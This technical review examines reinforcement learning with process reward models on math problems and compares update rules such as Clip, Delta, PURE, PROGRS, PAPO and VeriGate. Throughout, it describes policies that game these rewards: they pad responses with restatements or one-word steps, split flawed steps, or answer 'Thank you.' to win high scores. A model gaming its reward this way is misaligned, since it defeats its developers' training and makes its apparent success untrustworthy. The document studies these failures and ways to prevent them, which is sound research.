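Agrawal and colleagues split the wrong responses into those with high and low PRM scores to find out what the PRM was rewarding. The PRM-as-outcome policy produced more high-scoring wrong responses than the VeriGate policy across a wide range of cut-offs. The high-scoring wrong responses generally had more words and steps than the low-scoring ones, and they contained certain stylistic and structural words disproportionately often.

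In one example, a circle is inscribed in a square, a second square in that circle, and a second circle in that square. The task is to find the ratio of the smaller circle's area to the larger square's, which is π/8. The high-scoring response uses numbered steps with headings, but its first step only lists the shapes and restates the question, and the response goes on to reach a wrong answer.

Multiplying step scores penalises longer responses, so the PRM must have given very high scores to almost every step of these responses. A ten-step response needs an average step score of about 0.98 to reach a product of 0.8. But the comparison was between two groups of wrong responses, so it doesn't establish that length or wording caused the high scores. The experiments that added restatements to fixed solutions are better evidence of the cause because they changed one feature at a time.

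A policy can also learn a much narrower habit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed.

### Scoring the same responses with a second PRM

If a policy has learned a quirk of one PRM, another PRM may not share it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore scored the responses of both trained policies with Math-Shepherd's PRM as well as the Qwen PRM used in training:

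| Training method | Qwen PRM score | Math-Shepherd PRM score | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM-as-outcome reward | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

The PRM-as-outcome run scores high under the Qwen PRM but evidently not under the second PRM. Together with an outcome reward near zero, this is good evidence that training exploited features peculiar to the Qwen PRM.

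The table gives less support to Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that VeriGate improved the policy's reasoning. Both trained policies answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly, and VeriGate's did no better than the other. Its responses may have come closer to a solution, but a higher score from Math-Shepherd's PRM is weak evidence of that, because a PRM trained on the same data found few of the errors on hard problems. The table also has no scores for the policy before training, so we can't tell whether VeriGate raised the Math-Shepherd score or the PRM-as-outcome run lowered it.

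The scores are also too high in absolute terms. If the product of the step scores estimates the probability that every step is correct, its average shouldn't be much higher than the share of correct answers, though exceptions are possible, such as sound responses cut off at the length limit. The Qwen PRM's average is about 30 times that share for the PRM-as-outcome policy and about 13 times for VeriGate. VeriGate's responses seem to have exploited the PRM less, but their scores were still far too high.

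### A larger policy and a different PRM

Training on PRM scores alone doesn't always do this much harm. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on the full MATH set, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended at 14.2% on MATH-500 with the Qwen PRM as its only reward and 39.8% with the outcome check. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 61.0% and 61.7%.

The larger policy may have been more robust because it started out stronger, with more correct solutions for the PRM to reward. But the two runs also had different length limits, and only the larger policy was trained through LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA may have limited how far the policy could move. These runs therefore can't establish that over-optimisation diminishes with size.

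The choice of PRM also made a large difference. With Math-Shepherd's PRM as the only reward, a policy (apparently the smaller one) reached 36.2% on MATH-500, more than twice the result with the Qwen PRM. The Qwen PRM is much better at finding errors in fixed solutions, so this is an exception to the idea that a PRM with a better audit result is a safer reward. Agrawal and colleagues don't explain it, but Math-Shepherd's PRM may put more weight on the final answer, which would leave the policy less to gain from well-presented steps.

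Setlur and colleagues also report lasting gains with a fixed PRM, but they kept the outcome reward alongside the predicted progress. *PRPO* (2026) reports early collapse when process rewards were the only signal. But keeping an outcome term isn't complete protection, as the video-editing model described earlier shows.

### Retraining the reward model during the run

An obvious way to keep a reward model reliable as the policy's responses change is to go on training it on the new ones. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a developer uses $k$ reward models in succession, each for an equal part of the distance $d$, the final gold score should be

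$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The benefit over a single reward model is $\beta d \log k$, so going from one model to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up.

AgentPRM uses a version of this procedure. After each round, Choudhury collected rollouts from the new policy and trained a new PRM on them. Success on 134 unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds, gains of 12, 16 and 3 games. Retraining probably helped, since success levelled off within each round and usually rose again with a new PRM. But each round also trained the policy for longer, and these figures don't include a run trained for the same number of steps with the original PRM.

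Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, made a more direct comparison in mathematics, though with a reward model that scores whole responses. The model sees the reference answer and judges whether the response matches it. They trained two small policies with GRPO on 10,000 problems, once with this reward model fixed, once with it updated during training, and once with an answer-checking program instead. The averages below cover five tests:

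| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Answer-checking program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(For the fixed model with Qwen, the paper prints an average of 38.9%, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, as its training reward jumped to almost 1.0. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy continued to improve. Updating the reward model prevented the collapse in both policies, but its advantage over using the answer-checking program alone was only about half a percentage point.

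An audit of accuracy on fixed responses would not have predicted this difference. On VerifyBench, a test for answer checkers, the fixed reward model judged 89.4% of responses correctly and the updated model stayed at about 89.7% throughout training, yet only one led to a collapse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a similar result for reward models that reason before they score. They did better than answer-only models on validation data, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when a policy trained on them.

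Hong and colleagues update the reward model with pairs of responses. The program picks one response it marks correct from the group, and a language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model is then trained to score the original above the altered copy. The program suits this purpose because it rarely passes a wrong answer. On VerifyBench, 345 of the 360 responses it passed were correct, although it rejected 204 other correct responses.

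*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to step-level rewards in a method called PRIME. Its PRM is a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for each token compares that model's probability for the token with a reference model's:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid \text{preceding text})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid \text{preceding text})}$$

Here β is only a scale factor. The sum of the token rewards, passed through the function σ used in PRISM's loss, gives a predicted probability that the whole response is correct. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that this prediction matches the outcome check, so the PRM can learn from every new batch without step labels.

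PRIME's developers report an average improvement of 15.1% on several reasoning tests, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that had only learned from worked examples. That gain includes the benefit of the outcome reward, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes as a separate part of PRIME's advantage. We therefore can't tell from it how much the token rewards added, or whether updating the PRM delayed over-optimisation.

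The outcome labels also constrain only the sum of the token rewards. For a three-step response, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 fit the label as well as 0, 0 and 2, although they credit different steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises this kind of PRM for learning from whole responses and then scoring unfinished ones. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), which proposes a rival method, says that PRIME's step-level credit is only as good as what its PRM learns during the run.

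Neither method helps much on all-fail prompts. Cooper needs a correct response to build a training pair, so it skips the reward-model update for prompts without one. PRIME keeps only prompts with both correct and wrong responses. Training the PRM on all-fail prompts would give every response the same label. This might lower the PRM's scores for all of them, but the labels wouldn't indicate which response came closest to a solution.

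## Experiments on how step scores are turned into updates

Training on step scores can go wrong because of the scores or because of the rule that turns them into advantages. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the policy, problems and PRM the same and changing only the rule. If training collapses under one rule but not another, errors in the scores can't fully explain the collapse. Several research groups have run such experiments since 2024, and their results suggest that the rule caused the fastest collapses. But where the PRM was the only reward, a better rule only delayed the policy's exploitation of the PRM's errors.

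### Capping scores and taking differences

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained the small open model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step also earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The PRM's labels came from eight continuations per step, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

The policy learned to write many very short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97 although they contain no mathematics. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The response scored 146 in total.

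This response shows both possible faults. The PRM wrongly scored an empty step 0.98. It rightly gave the later steps low scores, but the policy still gained from them because the scores are summed and any positive score raises the total. At 0.13 each, 39 meaningless steps add as much reward as a correct answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two changes to the rule. Let $r_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of a response with $K$ steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

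$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one:

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

If we add up Delta's rewards from step $k$ to the end, every later score is added once and subtracted once, so only $r_k$ is left. The last step gets no process reward because the outcome check already evaluates it.

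Response B to the fraction problem, with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40, shows what happens to padding. Suppose the policy inserts four restatements after step 2, which the PRM scores at 0.90 each, or adds four nonsense steps at the end, which it scores at 0.15 each:

| Rule | Response B | With four restatements | With four nonsense steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.60 | 6.20 | 3.20 |
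| Clip, with η = 0.90 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −4.10 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the sum, both kinds of padding raise the total reward. With Clip, the restatements add nothing and the nonsense lowers the total by 3 points. Delta's total depends only on the score of the first step, so later padding doesn't affect it.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, but the reversal removes the guarantee that wrong scores do no lasting harm. The rewards from any step to the end of the solution add up to that step's own score, so a step that the PRM overrates still gets too high a return. Delta therefore stops rewarding length but still rewards false positives. Clip never gives a reward above zero, so it penalises even a sound step that scores below the threshold, which favours short solutions.

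Gao, Xu and colleagues tested each rule with the same policy and PRM, adding the process reward to the outcome reward. The table gives accuracy on MATH when the policy always picks its most likely next token (greedy) and when it samples. The untrained policy scored 24.9% with greedy decoding and 16.8% with sampling.

| Process reward added to the outcome check | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 27.1% |
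| Sum of scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Normalised scores as in *DeepSeekMath*, after two epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| The same, after five epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Changing only the rule raised greedy accuracy from 11% to 31%. Normalising the scores before adding them, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline, which makes sense because a response still gains from every step that scores above average. Gao, Xu and colleagues also tried penalising each step and dividing by length on artificially padded solutions, but with either method the padded version could still score higher than the correct original.

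The benefit over the outcome check alone is much smaller, about one point when Clip and Delta are combined. The paper also reports improvements over the outcome check for larger models, with one exception in greedy accuracy. So the better rules stopped the PRM from doing harm and perhaps made it slightly useful.

Bounding the total reward isn't enough if a later normalisation rescales it. Wang's experiments rescaled it this way, and training still collapsed even though agents also earned the differences between neighbouring steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues used PPO with a fixed weight on the process reward, so they didn't test Clip or Delta under that kind of normalisation.

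### The lowest score instead of the sum

Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rate each solution by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should do the same. In their method, PURE, the value of a step is the lowest score still to come. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in the response, the return for step $t$ is

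$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w. \end{cases}$$

The steps up to the worst one share its score because they led to it, and the steps after it don't count.

Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. To match this, the next table rescales the scores for response B, with its four restatements, to run from −1 to 1, so 0.95 becomes 0.9 and 0.30 becomes −0.4. The last two columns show the returns before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

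| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the numerator and denominator | 0.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| 2. Write the equation | 0.9 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 to 6. Restate the problem | 0.8 each | 2.6, 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 | −0.4 each |
| 7. Expand the bracket wrongly | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 8. Solve and answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Without the restatements, the first step's return would be 1.2 with the sum and −0.4 with the minimum. Padding raises it to 4.4 with the sum and leaves it unchanged with the minimum. The sum also rewards the six steps that only prepare the solution and penalises the two that attempt it. Cheng and colleagues saw policies learn this pattern and produce responses that discussed how to approach the problem but never solved it.

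In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then lets the usual software add up the results:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As $T$ approaches zero, this gives the exact minimum. Cheng and colleagues used $T = 0.1$, which gives −0.35 to step 7 in the table, −0.02 to step 8 and almost zero to the others.

For the main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems. All runs with step scores used the same PRM, which they had trained on PRM800K. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25, and adding outcome checks on some of the problems didn't prevent it. By step 80, average accuracy on five tests was around 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. When they used the minimum step score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Only this rule differed, so summing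 the scores caused the early collapse.

Using the minimum did not make the PRM safe as the only reward. At about training step 270, the PRM score kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and this happened in every run that used PRM scores alone. The policy had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so it can't account for the missing solution that should follow, and it doesn't mark a polite phrase as a mistake.

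Taking the minimum step score probably encourages such responses, because every further step is another chance of a low score and a response that attempts nothing avoids that risk. The minimum can therefore reward the policy for writing too little, whereas summing rewarded it for writing too much. Writing too little took about ten times as many training steps to appear. These runs also used half the learning rate of the runs with outcome checks, so it might have appeared sooner at the full rate.

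In one version of the rule, Cheng and colleagues used the other responses' average step reward as a baseline and subtracted it at every step. If two responses had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more, and the policy ended up writing its whole solution as a single step. They replaced this with a baseline computed over tokens.

### Answer checks on a tenth of the problems

Cheng and colleagues prevented the collapse into empty responses by adding a few outcome checks. They gave reference answers to a random tenth of the problems, about 800, and trained on those with both the PRM and the outcome check. The other 7,200 had only the PRM. The table shows average accuracy on five tests:

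| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| PRM on all problems | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Outcome check on all problems | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM on all, outcome check on a tenth | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Checking outcomes on a tenth of the problems may have been enough because the habit of writing "Thank you." is the same on every problem. "Thank you." fails every outcome check, and if another response in the group passes, the update makes the phrase less likely, including on unchecked problems. The effect wouldn't carry over for a false positive that is peculiar to one problem, such as a plausible method that fails only there. An outcome check would also add nothing on a prompt where every response fails.

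The size of the gains is less certain than the table suggests. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which hides the late collapse of the PRM-only runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beats the outcome check by 5.0 points, but 4.5 of those come from one test, AMC 2023, where it solved nine more of only 40 problems. The gains for the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are spread over more tests.

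The balance between the process and outcome rewards also matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process reward for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive responses had begun to reach the correct answer, and five updates after the first one appeared, all of the policy's responses were repetitive. The outcome check marked these responses correct, and the PRM's training data contained no such text. Marking repetitive responses as wrong hardly helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

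### Centring the scores of wrong responses

The methods so far treat correct and wrong responses alike when they process the PRM's scores. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the scores of wrong responses only. Their method, PROGRS, starts with the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome check and adds a weighted process score:

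$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde{S}_i, \qquad \tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if response } i \text{ is correct} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

$S_i$ is the merged PRM score of the response, and $\bar{S}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the mean over the wrong responses in the group.

In one example, the task is to maximise an expression in four positive numbers. The policy assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt{5})/4$, about 0.81. The argument is tidy, and its merged score is 0.736. Centring subtracts the average score of the group's wrong responses, 0.643, which reduces the bonus to 0.093.

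PROGRS merges the step scores by averaging them in windows of three steps and lowering the average when the scores in a window differ. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70, which this penalty reduces to 0.47. The result lies between the average and the minimum, so one bad step counts for more than in a plain average.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues claim that centring leaves the expected update as it was and only reduces its variance. This would be true if they subtracted the same number from every response. For a single sampled response $o$, the part of the update that centring removes is proportional to $\nabla \log \pi(o)$ if $o$ is wrong and zero otherwise. Its average is

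$$\sum_{o\ \text{wrong}} \pi(o)\,\nabla \log \pi(o) = \nabla \sum_{o\ \text{wrong}} \pi(o) = \nabla(1-p) = -\nabla p,$$

where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. Summed over all possible responses, the probabilities add up to 1 and the gradient is zero. Summed over the wrong ones, they add up to the probability of failure, which the policy can change.

Let $m$ be the average PRM score of the policy's wrong responses. Without centring, and leaving out λ, those responses contribute on average

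$$\nabla\big[(1-p)\,m\big] = (1-p)\,\nabla m \;-\; m\,\nabla p.$$

The first term moves the policy towards the wrong responses that the PRM scores higher. The second lowers the success rate, because a positive score for a wrong response reinforces it. Centring removes the second term and leaves the first almost unchanged.

PROGRS doesn't centre the scores of correct responses, and these push the other way. If they average $c$, the PRM's total push on the success rate is $(c-m)\nabla p$ without centring and $c\,\nabla p$ with it. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured $m$ at about 0.56. If $c$ were 0.90, centring would raise the push towards correct answers from 0.34 to 0.90. Centring therefore changes the expected update for the better.

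The ablation fits this analysis. The policy is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with eight responses per prompt and the same PRM throughout:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check only | 68.4% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 31.3% |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8% | 54.0% | 20.2% | 30.8% |
| PROGRS without the penalty for uneven scores | 71.8% | 50.5% | 20.2% | 33.5% |
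| PROGRS | 74.9% | 59.0% | 22.1% | 35.1% |

Removing the centring lowers accuracy by 7 points on MATH-500 and 4 on OlympiadBench, so the policy does no better on either than with the outcome check alone. In another test, with four responses per prompt, the whole group's mean score was subtracted from every PRM score. This leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS.

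Part of the gain might come from putting more weight on correctness. The ablations don't include a run that would test this, with ordinary PRM scores and a similar increase in the weight of the outcome reward. The results for a 7-billion-parameter policy are mixed. PROGRS did best on MATH-500 (81.5%), but on AMC 2023 it scored 57.0%, compared with 66.0% for a run with the outcome check alone.

If the policy has no chance of solving a prompt, $p$ and its gradient are zero and the original claim holds. Centring is then the same as subtracting the group's mean, and only the PRM's ranking of the failures remains. The tidy answer of 3/4 would get a positive advantage in such a group. In a group with one success in eight, each failure gets −0.38 from the outcome check, so the same answer would become less likely unless λ were above 4. PROGRS doesn't divide the process scores by their standard deviation,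 so λ still limits the size of the update when every response fails, unlike the weight in GRPO.

The measurements also show that a PRM may distinguish only weakly between failures on the same prompt. Centring removes only what the wrong responses to the same prompt have in common, and it reduced the variance of the wrong responses' scores from 0.081 to 0.020. About three quarters of the variation was therefore between prompts. Only the remaining quarter can be used to rank failures on the same prompt, and it includes the PRM's errors.

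### Comparing only the correct responses

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, go further and give wrong responses no process reward. They sum two advantages. The first is GRPO's usual one, from the outcome check. The second normalises the process scores with the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses alone, and is zero for every wrong response. By the same reasoning as for PROGRS, the second part affects which correct responses the policy prefers but does not push the success rate up or down. On an all-fail prompt both parts are zero, so the process scores have no effect.

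Tan and colleagues scored responses with a general-purpose language model of 20 billion parameters rather than a step-level PRM. Given the problem and a reference solution, the model rates the whole response 0, 0.5 or 1. When they used this rating as the only reward for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% by training step 300. Responses then kept getting longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward approached its maximum. The policy had learned to get high ratings for wrong solutions, even though the rating model was given the reference solution.

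Tan and colleagues' combined method reached 51.3%, compared with 46.3% for the outcome check alone. Multiplying the outcome reward by the rating also gives wrong responses no reward, but it reached only 46.7%. They attribute the lower score partly to groups where every response is correct. Those groups can't explain the difference, because in them the product equals the rating and both methods produce the same advantages.

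The difference must come from mixed groups, where they also say a single normalisation weakens the process signal. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, with reasoning rated 1 in two of them and 0.5 in the other two. Normalising the product gives the well-reasoned correct responses +1.51, the flawed correct ones +0.30 and the wrong ones −0.90. PAPO gives them +2, 0 and −1, which widens the gap between good and flawed reasoning from 1.21 to 2.

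### Using only the position of the first error

Benchmarks such as ProcessBench test whether a PRM can find the first wrong step, but training usually relies on the exact values of its scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the scores only to locate the first error. In a response that fails the outcome check, the first step with a PRM score below 0.8 counts as the first error. The tokens before it, which they call the good prefix, get a value of 0.5, and the rest get 0. All tokens of a correct response get 1. The advantage is a token's value minus the group mean, which is computed by averaging the token values within each response and then averaging across responses. The result is not divided by the standard deviation.

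We can apply this to the four responses to the fraction problem, assuming all steps are equally long. Every step of response A gets +0.69. In response B, the PRM score first drops below 0.8 at step 3, where the mistake is, so the first two steps get +0.19 and the last two get −0.31. Response C is wrong from the first step, so all its steps get −0.31.

Response D also gets −0.31. The rule gives no credit when the PRM finds no error in a response known to be wrong, and the PRM never scores D below 0.8. The false positive that earned D an advantage of +0.82 when the PRM replaced the outcome check therefore has no effect here. However, D's three correct steps also get no credit. If a second copy of C replaces A, every response fails, but the first two steps of B still get +0.44.

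The threshold comes from a trial on the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a tendency to accept wrong steps, so a higher cut-off suits it:

| Position of the error according to the PRM | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 61.3% | 63.2% |
| Too early | 11.2% | 25.0% |
| Too late | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| No error found | 12.9% | 4.5% |

A wrong step gets credit only when the PRM places the error too late, and the higher cut-off halves how often this happens. Liu, Yu and colleagues also compared the PRM with OpenAI's o1 on 300 wrong responses sampled during training, and the PRM placed the error later than o1 did in 9.3% of them. This is somewhat reassuring about how the PRM handles text from a policy in training, although the responses came from the first three epochs, when the policy had had little time to adapt.

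The policy found one way to exploit the rule. It marks its own steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, so it can split a large step that contains a mistake into several small ones. The correct pieces before the mistake then join the good prefix and earn credit. When Liu, Yu and colleagues rewarded the whole good prefix, the number of steps rose substantially. They reduced the effect by leaving the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the problem's text, unrewarded. This length is a rule of thumb that they say is unlikely to be best everywhere.

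Three policies were trained on MATH problems, and accuracy was averaged over eight tests. The two middle columns show earlier methods that give a failed response one merged process reward. The first adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward, and the second uses the share of steps before the first error.

| Policy | Outcome check only | Average PRM score added | Share of correct steps | Good prefix |
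|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking mode | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

The method scores 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than the outcome check. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, about two thirds of the gain comes from a single competition, where accuracy was 12.9% instead of 5.4%. With 128 attempts per problem on the AIME tests, the improvement was 2.5 to 6.6 points, so the method seems to have widened the set of problems the policies can solve at all.

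An experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because it had no control for the number of attempts. They took 30 AIME problems, found some on which a policy failed all 32 attempts, and let it continue 32 times from each of the good prefixes of those attempts. At least one continuation succeeded on eight problems. But up to 32 prefixes with 32 continuations each make up to 1,024 attempts. A policy with a 0.5% success rate would fail 32 attempts in a row 85% of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024. The results show that failed responses contain useful work only if continuing from the prefixes worked better than making the same number of fresh attempts.

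### Comparing the rules on equal terms

These studies used different policies, problems and PRMs, so their headline figures can't rank the methods. The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *PRPO*, which introduces another rule and reruns PURE beside it. PRPO gives each token the score of its own segment, normalised with fixed numbers, plus the response's outcome reward relative to the group:

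$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - 0.5}{0.289} + \left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)$$

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Later segments don't add to the credit of earlier ones, so padding a response doesn't accumulate credit. But a high PRM score can outweigh the penalty for a failed answer. If the outcome reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and one response in eight succeeds, a failed response loses 0.25, while a segment that scores 0.90 gains 1.38.

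PRPO and PURE both trained on 12,000 MATH problems, apparently with the same PRM. The table gives accuracy on 500 test problems:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check only | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| Average PRM score added to the outcome reward | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PURE | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |

PRPO solved one more problem than PURE with the smaller policy and three more with the larger one, differences that could easily be chance. The conditions weren't quite equal either, because every method except PURE had a penalty for responses longer than 1,024 tokens, and each run stopped at a different epoch. For the smaller policy, the result for the outcome check alone comes from epoch 2, while the results for the other three rules come from epochs 7 to 10.

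Details that receive less attention than the rule had far larger effects. PRPO cuts a response into segments at the tokens where the policy was most uncertain. This gave an accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 29.8% for segments of equal length and 2.4% for cuts at random places. When the PRM scores were normalised with the mean and standard deviation of the current responses instead of fixed numbers, the best accuracy was nearly the same (64.0%), but accuracy dropped to almost zero from the sixth epoch, which a table of best results would not show.

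Adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward produced small gains in one study and small losses in another. In *PRPO*, it improved both policies, by 2.8 and 1.2 points. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested a version of this rule with the same PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and all three of their policies scored 2 to 3 points lower on MATH-500 than with the outcome check alone. This may be because their version put 80% of the weight on the process score.

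Only the large differences between update rules persist when the policy, the problems and the PRM stay the same. Summing the step scores led to collapse in two independent studies, which used PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. Rules that don't reward extra steps avoided the collapse in both. Centring the scores of wrong responses changed the MATH-500 result by about 7 points, though only one group has reported this. The evidence doesn't show a reliable difference between PURE, PRPO and a plain average of the step scores.

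## Training on all-fail prompts with a learned process reward

Most experiments on update rules use step scores on both all-fail prompts and mixed groups, so they don't isolate the scores' effect where every sample fails. The good-prefix rule of Liu and colleagues, for example, gives credit in both cases, and its gains could come from either. A cleaner experiment uses the learned score only on all-fail prompts and only the outcome check on the rest. At least two published methods do this, one with a PRM and one with a general-purpose language model given a reference solution.

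### How VeriGate switches between rewards

Agrawal and colleagues published VeriGate, the method with a PRM, in May 2026. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses and a program checks their final answers. If some are correct and others wrong, the update is ordinary GRPO. If all eight are correct, the reward produces no update. The PRM scores the steps only when all eight are wrong. Each step's advantage then comes from the sum of its own score and all later ones, normalised within the group.

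We can apply this to an all-fail group for the fraction problem, made up of responses B and D and two copies of C:

| Response | Step scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| B (wrong at step 3) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.40 | +1.27, +0.17, −0.94, −1.28 |
| C (wrong at step 1) | 0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50 | +0.34, +0.11, −0.47, −1.17 |
| D (wrong at step 4) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | +2.43, +1.33, +0.22, −0.82 |

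Response D comes closest to a solution and gets the highest advantage at every position. But the first step of C also gets a positive advantage, although it is wrong and has the lowest score in the group. This happens because earlier steps have more later scores added to their advantage, which raises the advantage of every first step and lowers that of every final step. When all responses have the same number of steps, this effect cancels over many groups, and the policy moves from C's opening towards those of B and D. The effect favours longer responses if the number of steps varies, as the earlier example with two and four steps showed.

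Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the PRM. They capped responses at 512 tokens for the smaller policy and 2,048 for the larger one. They used no KL penalty, so an all-fail prompt would not have changed the policy under ordinary GRPO.

### What the gate contributes

The paper's ablations on the smaller policy remove the gate and the step-level formula separately. The last column, calculated for this report, averages all six tests, including three not shown in the table (AIME 2024, Minerva and OlympiadBench).

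| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check only, GRPO | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Outcome check only, Dr. GRPO | 71.8% | 44.4% | 15.7% | 26.6% |
| Merged PRM score on every prompt | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Merged PRM score on all-fail prompts only | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
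| VeriGate without adding up later scores | 70.9% | 38.4% | 21.7% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

The gate raises the average more than the step-level formula does. It adds 16.7 points when the reward is the merged PRM score and 6.1 points with VeriGate's step advantages. The step-level formula adds 11.6 points without the gate, but only 1.1 with it. On GSM8K, gating the merged score is enough to bring accuracy back from 31.2% to 71.0%.

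Most of that improvement, however, comes from keeping the PRM away from prompts where it would have done harm, which returns the policy to roughly the accuracy it reaches with no PRM. Using the gated PRM on all-fail prompts adds 3.0 points over ordinary GRPO with VeriGate and 1.9 with the merged score. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM and leaves out the division by the standard deviation, gains 1.8 points and has the best result on MATH-500. The paper doesn't report a run that adds the gated PRM to Dr. GRPO, so we don't know whether the two gains would add up.

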